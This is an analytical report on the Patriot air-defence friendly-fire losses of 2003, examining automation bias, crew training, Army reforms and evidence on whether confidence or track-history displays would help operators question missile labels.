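The laboratory's study began with a request from General Vane at Fort Bliss. He found the 18 percent rate unacceptable and complained of operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where such losses were almost inevitable, rather than have the two shootdowns reconstructed again. His complaint gave the work its name, the Patriot Vigilance project.

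Hawley's team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 on the investigation, using published methods for studying human error and conducting case studies. They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched crews train and operate. Hawley describes no experiment in which crews tried a different display. The team briefed Vane in October 2004.

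Their causal model starts with what they called "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators. According to Hawley, the developers paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how they affected the reliability of the whole system. The Army then made matters worse by not telling crews about known weaknesses in classification, and by what the classified inquiry called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Hawley attributes that phrase to the Army board in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) and says it was aimed at both developers and users.

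The crews are the next step in the model. The Army trained them in fixed routines and tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions at batteries and battalion command posts. They were poorly prepared to catch the computer's mistakes and relied on it too much. The last step is the shootdowns. The model is deliberately broad, so it doesn't show details such as whether anyone opened a track's data page.

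The Army board's harshest known criticism was of training. It objected to "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. It also wanted the Army to "re-look the level of expertise required" to operate the system. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" for the underlying problem, in which crews feel ready for combat because they are good at the routines, but then have trouble departing from them.

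All these lines reached the public through Hawley, who had long worried about Patriot's automation, which gave him a reason to quote the passages about training and trust. The board may have written just as much about software or radar interference. But two Army documents from 2003, before his project began, support the criticism of training. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* warned that units' focus on a standard qualification called Table VIII limited their ability to carry out their missions. According to the briefing quoted by Government Executive, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air "have atrophied".

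Hawley's team recommended that the Army rethink Patriot's automation so that operators made the real firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews. Hawley notes that the Defense Science Board made similar recommendations a month after his briefing. The board's task force had finished its work in June, so its recommendations did not come from the briefing, but both groups relied heavily on Army evidence.

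### Automation bias as a diagnosis

Hawley called the crews' part in the losses automation bias, which means relying on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants. A person may miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it, or may act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated directions, even though they could have checked other information that contradicted the directions. In another experiment, people who had to justify their performance made fewer such errors.

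The diagnosis only partly fits the shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado sent an IFF query before firing and, according to Scharre, asked other units whether they saw an anti-radiation missile. These checks were unlikely to find contrary evidence, but the fact that the crew made them is hard to reconcile with what Hawley calls "an absolute and unthinking trust in automation".

The unread speed data on 2 April is better evidence of bias. People at two batteries and a command post accepted the missile label, and nobody is known to have checked it in time. But if the tactical director meant only to ready the launchers, as Hawley believes, nobody accepted a recommendation to fire, and the launch resulted from a misunderstanding about the engagement mode as well as the mistaken belief that the aircraft was a missile.

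Whether trust was unwarranted also depends on what a crew could know. The subjects in the experiment had contradictory information, but Patriot crews had never learned about the weaknesses that the tests had revealed. They trusted the computer more than it deserved and had little chance to realise it. Hawley similarly warns against blaming the operators for decisions that others had made years earlier. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats Patriot as a case of an organisation institutionalising automation bias.

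Hawley observes that his team's diagnosis matched the concerns Vane had raised at the start. Vane may have been right, but researchers who set out to explain a lack of vigilance are also more likely to find one.

### Where the ten seconds came from

Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, is also the source of a frequently repeated description of the Patriot console. She wrote that the displays were "confusing and often incorrect", that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and that they lacked training. She cites a 2003 report by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, the headquarters over the Patriot units, but doesn't quote it or give a page. The citation could cover all three claims or only some of them.

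The passage has other errors. She dates the war to 2004 and says that three pilots died, although one of the three was a navigator. The passage is also vaguer than her account of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. She explains that the ship's display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out, but she names no comparable fault in Patriot. "Often incorrect" could refer to false tracks and wrong labels, in which case the screen accurately displayed the computer's mistakes.

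Cummings's ten seconds may have come from a general timeline. Bertuccelli, who was also at MIT, credited the 32nd Command with the sequence that allows 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for an officer to verify the target, and 20 seconds for preparing the missile. This is a guess, but if Cummings used the same material, her figure could be the minimum time for a check rather than a fixed limit on a veto.

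Hawley gives a similar figure for the Tornado, without a source. He had read the inquiry reports, so his figure deserves some weight, but he uses it to show how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, and the console had not labelled the Tornado as one. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) cite CBS News for the claim that operators have only "a few seconds" for a veto, and a few pages later they quote the British figure of about one minute.

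| Time | Who gave it | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| About one minute | The RAF Board | The Tornado battery's time to decide whether to engage |
| Less than 10 seconds | Hawley | The decision time in the Tornado case |
| Ten seconds | Cummings | Time to veto the computer, with no incident specified |
| 10 to 60 seconds | Bertuccelli, crediting the 32nd Command | Verifying and identifying a target in general |
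| A few seconds | Bode and Watts | Time for a veto in general |
| Less than ten seconds | Navy officials, according to White's father | The missiles' flight to the F/A-18 |

For the Tornado, one minute is the best figure for the decision time, because the RAF Board had statements from American witnesses and was describing that particular decision. An operator probably had to authorise that shot rather than veto an automatic launch. Ten seconds fits 2 April better, when the launch was automatic and the missiles arrived almost at once, but no inquiry has published a decision time for that night.

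The philosophy paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* repeats the claim in less detail, citing an earlier paper by Cummings for the statement that automation bias was "implicated" in the Patriot losses. When the same diagnosis appears in several places, it may be one author's judgement repeated.

### Display, training, doctrine or nominal control

Training and doctrine explain both losses better than IFF does. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado had learned to engage early. On 2 April, commanders were relying on a standby arrangement, and the tactical director either did not know or had forgotten that it was dangerous. The two causes are hard to separate because a crew that has practised firing quickly is following doctrine. Better drills that taught the same response would not have helped much.

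The public case that the display was a main cause is weaker. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley wrote that Patriot's problems had more to do with the lack of "a well-defined and properly functioning work system", by which he meant everything inside and outside the unit that contributes to a decision to fire, than with the design of individual pieces of equipment. Even Cummings, whose description of the displays is often repeated, thought usability was only part of a deeper problem of responsibility. She worried that an interface could become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from what they do with a weapon.

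Hawley's ranking does not rule out problems with the display, however. Vane had complained that operators did not understand what their screens showed, which could have resulted from poor training, poor screens or both. The Army's specialists had spent years assessing controls and symbols, but Hawley's account does not indicate that they asked whether a symbol should indicate uncertainty.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) emphasizes how the military buys and develops software, using an earlier Patriot failure as an example. In 1991, a timing error caused a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to lose precision after running for a long time, and it failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that operators would keep the computer running long enough for the error to matter.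 The 2003 failure also followed from an untested assumption about what operators would do.

Bode and Watts go further and argue that human control over systems like Patriot had become nominal. They studied 28 air defence systems and concluded that operators need three things for meaningful control: an understanding of how the system selects targets and where it fails, an adequate picture of the situation, and the ability to question the computer's decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the first two, and with a minute to act, they had little chance to question the computer. The argument usefully connects training, communications and time pressure, which the inquiries tended to list separately, but it is less reliable on the technology. Bode and Watts write that Patriot's algorithm was "trained on a data set", whereas the RAF Board described criteria that people had programmed.

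The best evidence against Bode and Watts is Alpha Battery, which held its fire on 2 April despite a missile label. They could reply that Alpha had time that Echo lacked, so its control depended on luck. The disagreement is over whether better preparation could have given a crew under threat the same ability to doubt the label. In 2004 Hawley's team thought that expert crews and redesigned automation could restore effective control. By 2017 he was calling reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation", in a passage that Bode and Watts quote.

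## What was changed after 2003

The first change came soon after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force, by Riggs's account, took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval. This required no new software, screens or training. The computer could still label a jet as a missile, and a crew could still believe the label, but someone outside the Patriot network, who might know where friendly aircraft were flying, now had to agree before a battery fired. However, a crew with 30 to 45 seconds' warning of a short-range missile could lose most of that time to a radio call. Patriot units fired nothing more in the war, so nobody found out how much harm the delay would have done.

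### Authority to fire

The restriction did not last, at least as general policy. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017), a study for the US Army Research Institute, summarises the rules of the mid-2010s. Higher headquarters set priorities and could issue directives, but "nothing precludes the battery from taking actions in self-defense". Patriot units could engage missiles on their own, but aircraft engagements were generally controlled centrally, partly to reduce the risk of friendly fire.

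According to a footnote in the same study, air defence units engage ballistic missiles and air-to-surface missiles "based on classification, not identification". Anti-radiation missiles are a kind of air-to-surface missile, so the rule covers both labels that were wrongly given to friendly aircraft in 2003. More than a decade later, a unit could still fire at an object labelled as a missile before anyone had established whose it was.

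The rules for a particular deployment could be much tighter. Graves and colleagues found that some missions required exact permissions for specified situations, leaving crews little to decide. A diagram in Hawley's 2017 report also shows an Air Force authority above the battalion, with the power to approve engagements. It is unclear when the wartime restriction ended, or whether it survived in some theatres.

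The Army had a reason to keep self-defence. Graves and colleagues call the loss of a friendly aircrew a terrible tragedy, but write that it "pales in comparison" with a weapon of mass destruction reaching troops or a city. They add that there is no example from recent American combat of a crew's decision letting a hostile weapon through. They compare how bad each mistake would be, but not how often each is likely to happen. In 2003, both fatal mistakes were decisions or orders that led to a launch.

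The Army also replaced the standby arrangement that had failed on 2 April. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that Patriot gained a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. He says it had the same effect as putting the launchers on standby "but without the downside". The rest of the process presumably stayed automatic.

Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the launch on 2 April, if Hawley is right that the tactical director meant only to ready the launchers. It would have made readying the launchers and agreeing to fire separate actions, so a director who forgot which mode the batteries were in could not have started an engagement by accident. But Echo's crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, and might well have agreed to fire a few seconds later. Weapon Safe would have done little to protect the Tornado,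 because an operator probably authorised that shot.

### Classification software

The Army's main technical response was Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a new release of Patriot's software. It was meant to fix many of the deficiencies that had appeared in the war and that people generally blamed for the friendly-fire rate. In his 2007 report, Hawley mentions "wide-ranging software fixes" but does not list them. He does not say whether engineers narrowed the ARM criteria or found a way to reject false tracks caused by interference, which would have been the most direct remedies for the two labels.

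*PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, DOT&E's entry on Patriot for fiscal year 2005, describes an early flight test of PDB-6 in November 2005. A battery using the software detected and tracked a ballistic missile target, but its interceptor missed. The Army was still looking for the cause, which may have had nothing to do with labels. This kind of test shows whether Patriot can hit a missile, but testers would have to fly aircraft in front of it to find out whether it avoids firing at them.

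Two years after the war, DOT&E was still asking for the equipment needed to reproduce what happened near Karbala. It wanted battalion-level tests with simulators that could present realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, and it asked the Army for one or two more simulators as soon as possible. It also recommended testing Patriot during exercises with many types of aircraft.

The operational test of PDB-6 followed training that ran from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley's team evaluated how well the soldiers and the equipment worked together. The Army tested a new command arrangement as well as the software. It added a Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, to the battalion command post. If this worked, the centre would take over the decision to fire from the battery's cabin and the existing battalion post. Hawley read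 the change as an admission that having two people in a van run engagements "is no longer viable".

The centre had to give its staff a better picture of the airspace and still let them decide in time. These aims conflict because a larger team with more information usually takes longer to reach a decision.

Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire losses, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent" and similar to those of 2003. The conditions he lists include lost network connections, dropped tracks, and tracks that the system had matched incorrectly. He gives no counts, and none of his examples is specifically an aircraft labelled as a missile. But when a track is dropped or mismatched, the system can lose evidence that an object is friendly, such as an earlier identification by another unit.

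It is hard to tell how much the software was to blame. The soldiers had attended their training without reaching the required standard, and testers rewrote parts of the scenarios to work around the soldiers' weaknesses. Hawley warns that when crews are poorly prepared, nobody can separate a fault in the system from a fault in its operators. The test is therefore poor evidence about the software alone, but fairly good evidence that PDB-6 had not solved the problem when an ordinary unit operated it, which is what mainly matters to a pilot flying past the battery.

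The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the PDB-6 software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard required. Hawley's team nevertheless came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, with a promise to fix the problems later. Hawley complains that the request for release mostly ignored the weaknesses in training and human performance.

The Army's rules made this outcome likely. When a test exposed a fault in equipment or software, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan with a deadline, and an independent evaluator monitored its progress. The rules required no such plan for training problems, such as a crew's inability to use the software. The evaluator decided that it had no power to order the Army's training and field commands to produce one, so it could only tell them about the problem.

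A later test produced nearly the same finding. In Armed Forces Journal in 2011, Hawley quoted J. Michael Gilmore, the head of DOT&E, as saying that Patriot's growing complexity called for operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". Hawley does not name the software version tested. Ding quotes Hawley as complaining that developers still think a system is complete when acquisition ends: "when it's finished, it's finished."

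The decision to fire seems to have stayed with the battery rather than moving to the Fire Coordination Center. Graves and colleagues describe the officer and crew in the battery's cabin as making the final decision, with the same two consoles and a communications operator beside them. That was about ten years after the Army tested an alternative.

By 2017 Hawley had become less optimistic about automated weapons. He wrote that the Army did not grasp, and "to some extent still does not", how much more likely classification and identification mistakes were with Patriot than with Safeguard, the system from which Patriot took its automatic logic. This is an expert's opinion without an error rate to support it, but Hawley had by then spent more than a decade watching the Army try to fix the problem.

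### What the console shows

The best public description of the later console comes from Graves and colleagues, whose project ran from 2014 to 2016. The crews they watched still worked mainly from a radar scope, along with tabs, tables and lines of alert text. To learn about a track, an operator had to use several switches, indicators and tabs and combine the information himself. Some operators drew diagrams or wrote notes on the scope with a wax pencil. The cabin had almost no room for a checklist or another display.

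In these respects the console resembled the one from 2003. Operators apparently used the wax pencil because they needed to record what they thought about the tracks and the screen had no place for such notes.

None of these accounts describes the Army changing the console to show a confidence figure for a label, a track's earlier classifications, or the reasons for a classification. Hawley describes Weapon Safe and the new command centre but no change to the symbols. Graves and colleagues list the sources of information on the scope but mention none of the three.

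Neither Graves and colleagues nor Hawley mentions a change to the display, but this is only weak evidence that there was none. Graves and colleagues deliberately left sensitive features of Patriot out of their unclassified study, and Hawley was writing about crews and organisations. The Army could also have changed the display in later software or newer operator stations.

The largest planned change was a new network joining Patriot to other sensors and missile systems, with the Integrated Battle Command System as its command post. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues watched three days of testing for this network, but their 2019 paper, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, does not describe its screens. The benefit of adding different kinds of sensor would depend partly on the display. If the computer combines conflicting sensor reports into a single symbol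 without showing the conflict, the operator may have no more reason to doubt the symbol than before.

### Teaching crews to question a label

In 2003 Patriot crews had not learned that the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, told battalion commanders to teach them this. They asked trainers to make crews aware that the system's recommendations are usually, but not always, right, and to help them recognise when something looks wrong.

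The Defense Science Board wanted training to include surprises, but Hawley and Mares warned that inserting the events of 2003 into a scenario would not be enough. A crew that has practised for a returning F/A-18 labelled as a ballistic missile may recognise that mistake and miss a different one. Hawley and Mares also wanted crews to avoid both "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust". Echo Battery had come close to each in 2003.

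Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school then built a demonstration course. Experienced soldiers taught it, using separate training equipment and a method called deliberate practice, in which people work repeatedly on specific weaknesses and get feedback. According to the title of the team's draft report, which Hawley lists, the demonstration took place in the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which Riggs had accompanied in 2003.

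According to Hawley in Armed Forces Journal, the demonstration met all its goals, and Patriot units could then acquire the extra equipment. But there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part. He also writes that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army's personnel system keeps moving soldiers between jobs.

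When Graves and colleagues began work on their own course, about a decade after the Army's board of inquiry had criticised rote drills, they too found that training still consisted mostly of procedures. They interviewed 55 trainers and leaders and watched two battalions go through certification before deploying overseas. The crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day, but only once or twice a day did they have to make a real decision beyond setting priorities. When a crew did badly, trainers usually ran the same scenario again or a close variation.

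Lieutenants, who usually decide whether to fire, had the least formal training on Patriot when they joined their units. Their basic course lasted about 18 weeks, and only a fraction of it covered Patriot. The course for enlisted operators lasted 20 weeks, and the course for warrant officers lasted 35. Lieutenants learned more about Patriot in their units.

### The Cognitive Skills Trainer

To choose situations for the new course, the researchers asked 26 Patriot specialists what forced a crew to think. The resulting list had nine kinds of event. One was an erroneous or misclassified track, with examples that included ballistic missiles, anti-radiation missiles (ARMs), unusually slow tracks and bad data on a tab. Another was the launch of an ARM, which could also involve a misclassified track. The specialists evidently still thought that a crew might meet a wrong label, but the study does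 not report how often they had seen one.

The result was the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a set of five lessons on a laptop. Each lesson showed a series of still pictures of a radar scope during a fictional war in the southeastern United States. The trainee chose what to do and marked the facts that led to that choice. The program compared the answers with those agreed on by a panel of four Patriot specialists. The early lessons explained the specialists' reasoning at each step, and the later ones gave less help and required the trainee to handle more at once.

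The program also put the relevant data on one page, under the headings mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time, so trainees did not have to search through tabs as they would on a real console. This let them concentrate on judging the information, but it left out the searching that a crew has to do in combat. The program did not score trainees on speed.

The first lesson opened with an odd ballistic missile track, followed by an unknown track. The table shows how many of the 18 soldiers with scores for this lesson chose each response. They could choose more than one.

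| Response | Odd ballistic missile track | Unknown track |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the battalion's command post to verify the track | 9 | 18 |
| Wait and watch for changes | 4 | 13 |
| Put the track on engagement hold | 14 | Not offered |
| Report the track and the anomaly | 14 | Not offered |
| Set the track for automatic engagement | 1 | Not offered |
| Designate the track for manual engagement | Not offered | 2 |
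| Prepare to fire, look at the result and fire again if necessary | Not offered | 3 |
| Designate the track as hostile | Not offered | 2 |

The answers about the missile track are encouraging. Most soldiers stopped the system from firing at it automatically and reported the anomaly, and only one chose to let the system engage automatically. Fifteen cited the track's data as a reason for their decision. Alpha Battery's officers had made a similar check in 2003.

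But the soldiers were much more willing to wait and watch when a track was unknown than when it was labelled a missile. That could be sensible, since a missile leaves less time and a hold already prevents an automatic launch. It could also mean that the label still discouraged waiting, when waiting might have saved the Tornado. Asking the command post to verify a track is less reliable than it sounds, as the shootdown near Karbala had shown.

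In a harder lesson, ten ballistic missiles appeared while the battery's IFF equipment was not working properly. Thirteen of 17 soldiers chose to designate the first seven missiles for engagement, and three chose to wait for IFF to confirm the tracks were hostile. Crews cannot doubt every label, because a real missile never replies to IFF, and a crew whose caution might save an aircraft can also miss its chance to defend anyone.

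The researchers tested the course on 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Sixteen were enlisted Patriot operators and four were warrant officers. The study included no lieutenants, who most often make the decision to fire. Eleven of the 20 had held their current assignment for six months or less. The study had no comparison group.

Average scores fell from 76 percent in the first lesson to 64 percent in the second, and to between 42 and 53 percent in the last three. The later lessons were harder, so the drop does not mean that the soldiers got worse. The scores do not measure improvement either, because nobody took the same test before and after the course.

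The researchers relied on the soldiers' self-assessments. After the course, each soldier rated his or her skills as they had been before it and as they were now, on a scale from 0 to 7. The average rating for countering the "erroneous classification of tracks" rose from 3.72 to 4.33. The study reports a p-value of 0.05 for this skill and does not include it among the six, out of eleven, that it counts as significantly improved. The published test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

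Soldiers gave both ratings after spending two hours on the course, so they had an obvious reason to make the second one higher. The researchers also tested eleven skills at once, which makes chance findings more likely. Under the strictest common correction for this, a p-value would have to be below 0.0045 for a result to count as significant, and the lowest in the study was 0.009. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the course improved decisions in real operations.

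A questionnaire the soldiers filled in beforehand may be more informative. Fourteen of the 20 said their earlier Patriot training had "often" or "always" required them to analyse information to counter misclassified tracks, and three said it never had. This was a small group from one brigade, and the researchers did not watch the earlier training, but the answers suggest that training had changed since 2003.

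### What soldiers thought of automation bias

Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked worst, averaging 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias ranked second from the bottom, averaging 3.0. Most soldiers said their training had stressed the consequences of trusting the computer too much when deciding whether to fire, so they would not simply go along with it.

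The ranking could mean that the training had worked, but people who rely too much on a computer are not usually aware of it. Warrant officers, who tend to know the system best, worried about automation bias more than the others did, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison. Highly experienced soldiers also warned that operators could still rely too much on the system for things other than the decision to fire.

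The soldiers' main worry may be another form of the same problem. An operator who does not know how Patriot classifies an aircraft or missile has little basis for questioning the result, however often an instructor says that the computer can be wrong. Drzymala and colleagues found that the Army still taught and tested Patriot operation mainly as a set of procedures. A soldier might know which tab to adjust after an order but not how doing so would affect the system's performance. Soldiers said they had gained much of their deeper knowledge on their own, often during deployments.

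Some interviewees also described operators who lost track of the system's mode, or who turned off or ignored its alerts. Several dismissed the problem because training covered it, while others thought it could lead to friendly fire. The tactical director on 2 April 2003 had apparently made this kind of mistake. Weapon Safe offers some protection against such mistakes if the crew knows whether it is on.

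### The Red Sea and Kuwait

In December 2024 a US Navy ship in the Red Sea shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). Both aircrew ejected safely. The mistake resembles the one near Karbala, but the weapon was not a Patriot. The magazine's brief account does not specify whether a computer labelled the jet as a missile or the crew reached that conclusion another way.

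On 1 March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait, killing no one. Both governments acknowledged the mistake, but on 5 March they were still waiting for an investigation to explain it. New Lines Magazine reported that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was generally believed to be responsible, but also cited a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. Officials had not yet publicly established which weapon hit the F-15s or what label its operators had seen.

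## Would confidence or track history have helped?

No published experiment seems to have tested Patriot crews with a confidence figure for a missile label, or with a display that automatically draws every track's history. The case for either remedy depends on arithmetic and on experiments with other people and systems, including icing alarms and naval command centres.

### How often a missile label would be right

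Bayes' rule gives the probability that a track is a missile once the computer has labelled it as one. Write M for a missile, A for an aircraft and L for a missile label:

P(M | L) = P(L | M) × P(M) ÷ [P(L | M) × P(M) + P(L | A) × P(A)]

P(M) and P(A) are the shares of missiles and aircraft in the sky, based on the nine missiles and 41,000 sorties of 2003. P(L | M) is how often the computer labels a real missile correctly, and P(L | A) is how often it labels an aircraft as a missile. The Army has published neither of these two rates, so the values used for them here are assumptions.

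Suppose the computer labels 99 percent of missiles correctly, or 8.91 of the nine on average. If it also labels one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it produces 4.1 false labels, and 68 percent of its missile labels are right. If it mislabels one sortie in 1,000, it produces 41 false labels, and only 18 percent of its missile labels are right.

| Missiles among 41,000 sorties | Assumed rate of mislabelled sorties | Correct missile labels | False missile labels | Share of missile labels that are right |
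|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |
| 900 (invented) | 1 in 1,000 | 891 | 41 | 96% |

The bottom row describes a war with the same computer as the row above it but a hundred times as many incoming missiles. Crews who trusted every label would do well in that war but badly in Iraq.

The system made one error per 1,000 sorties, but its error rate per observation may have been lower, because each sortie gave it many chances to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with millions of possible observations, even very unlikely failures could cause losses. If all 60 fire units had watched every sortie, 41 false labels would amount to one mistake in 60,000 observations.

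The wartime record is limited, but it does not support the more favourable rate. The inquiries and Riggs's reporting together describe 18 apparently false missile labels: the Tornado, two F/A-18s and the 15 tracks that Echo Battery ignored. Adding the nine real missiles gives 27 labels, of which one in three would have been right. Most of the 18 are known only from unnamed soldiers describing one screen, and other batteries may have seen false labels that nobody reported.

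### A figure that ignores how rare missiles are

Before the computer labels a track, the odds against it being a missile are 41,000 to 9, or about 4,556 to 1. At the worse error rate, the computer gives a missile label to 99 percent of missiles and 0.1 percent of aircraft, so a missile is 990 times as likely to get one. Even with that label, a track is still about 4.6 times as likely to be an aircraft as a missile.

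If a console assumed that missiles and aircraft were equally common, the same label would produce odds of 990 to 1 in favour of a missile, and the screen would show 99.9 percent instead of 18 percent. That number would probably be worse for a crew than a plain symbol, because the crew would have even less reason to check.

For 95 percent of missile labels to be right, the computer could mislabel only about one sortie in 87,000, or fewer than one sortie in the whole war. The correct starting odds would also vary with place and time. A battery beside the approach to a friendly airfield should expect more aircraft than one under missile attack, so somebody would have to keep the odds up to date.

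A crew given an accurate 18 percent probability that a track was a missile could still have reason to fire. Firing is the better choice if letting a missile through is more than 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, assuming that the interceptor works and the crew has no time to learn more. A commander who expects chemical warheads might choose to fire on that basis. The probability is useful only if someone has decided beforehand how high it must be to justify a shot.

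### What people do when they know an aid's reliability

The experiments closest to the Patriot problem simulated an infantry device. A unit on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with IFF, the lack of a reply does little to show that the target is an enemy. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report for Canada's defence research agency, summarises these experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands.

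The experimenters recorded how often people shot enemies and how often they shot friends. They used these two rates to calculate each person's ability to tell the groups apart, called sensitivity, and general readiness to shoot, called response bias. Because the experimenters had set the proportion of enemies and the value of each outcome, they could also calculate the best level of readiness. Anyone whose readiness differed from this was relying on the device too much or too little.

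Participants were poor at estimating the device's reliability, but they trusted and relied on it appropriately when the experimenters told them the true figure. In a later experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways of displaying reliability. Sensitivity improved with a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell, and people relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the identification. For Patriot, this favours a missile symbol that fades as reliability falls, rather than a percentage on a page that an operator has to open.

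Bryant reports the direction of these effects but not their size. The first result also suggests that the Army could have helped crews without a new screen, by telling them what its own tests had shown.

But a general warning would not have told a crew which labels to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether it helped to show pilots how confident a system was from case to case. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and its pilots were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

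This is the best evidence for a confidence display, but the pilots, unlike a Patriot crew, could feel or see whether the aircraft was recovering and try something else if it wasn't. A crew that fires at the wrong target may not learn of the mistake until searchers find the wreckage, and on 2 April Echo's screens showed the engagement as a success.

A larger experiment, described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), found no overall benefit from showing people a computer's confidence in its advice. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A computer recommended one and was right 75 percent of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled its recommendations "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was lower, these students took longer and rejected more of the wrong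 advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

When the students were shown the reasons for a recommendation, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work less demanding. Adding a confidence figure to the reasons did not improve the results further, which counts against the idea that a low figure would prompt people to make better use of the evidence.

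Recent work on AI offers a possible explanation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed confident advice more often but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Hedged wording led people to accept less advice but did not make them more accurate. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not improve their use of an automated aid.

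A Patriot crew would have faced the same difficulty. The crew could not see the sky, so a low confidence figure would have helped only if they had other evidence to check, such as the track's speed, its past path or another unit's view.

### Showing where a track has been

The US Navy studied displays of track history after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Its programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), began by testing experienced officers on existing equipment. Under pressure, they confused track numbers, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what happened next.

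The programme's researchers then built a prototype display, described in Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison's *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. Its track history panel plotted a contact's speed, altitude, course and range, so that an officer could see changes without remembering earlier readings. The researchers designed it for decisions to shoot that had to be made in several seconds to two minutes. Another panel, "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against calling a track a threat, and the assumptions an officer had to accept to call it one. They expected this panel to reduce friendly fire.

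*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports a test of the prototype with eight expert Navy teams. Each team ran two crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios with the prototype and two without it. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but the difference disappeared by the end. They also spent less time asking one another about basic sensor data.

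The results do not show that track history prevents friendly fire, although the participants were experienced military officers doing something close to their real jobs. The researchers could not separate the effects of the individual panels. The significant improvement in the teams' actions was that they defended themselves more promptly against imminent threats. That is valuable on a ship, but the Patriot crews of 2003 were already quick to defend themselves.

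The prototype also had a panel that resembled a confidence display, with coloured squares showing how well a track's readings fitted those of a known threat. The officers did not much like it or use it as intended, and the researchers dropped it from the next version. The officers rated the quick graphical panels more highly, and thought the evidence list helped when data conflicted and they had time to read it.

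None of these groups closely matches the lieutenant and enlisted operators in a Patriot cabin. The Navy officers had far more experience, and the students were not doing a military task with lives at stake. *Leading the Convoy* found that military and civilian participants perceived the same simulation differently and made different decisions. The student results are therefore a reason to test a Patriot display on Patriot soldiers, but a poor basis for predicting the size of its effect.

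### An earlier flight path for the Tornado

According to the Ministry of Defence, ZG710 met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile (ARM) as it began its descent. If the radar had already tracked it for a few minutes, its path would have shown mostly a jet's cruise, with a slight dip at the end. An ARM just launched by an enemy aircraft would have no such track history. A crew that saw and understood the path would have had a good reason to wait, and waiting would probably have led the computer to reclassify the track.

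It isn't known how long the battery had been tracking the Tornado. If the radar had only just detected it, there would have been little track history to show. Some anti-radiation weapons can also cruise or loiter before they dive, so level flight would not have ruled out all of them.

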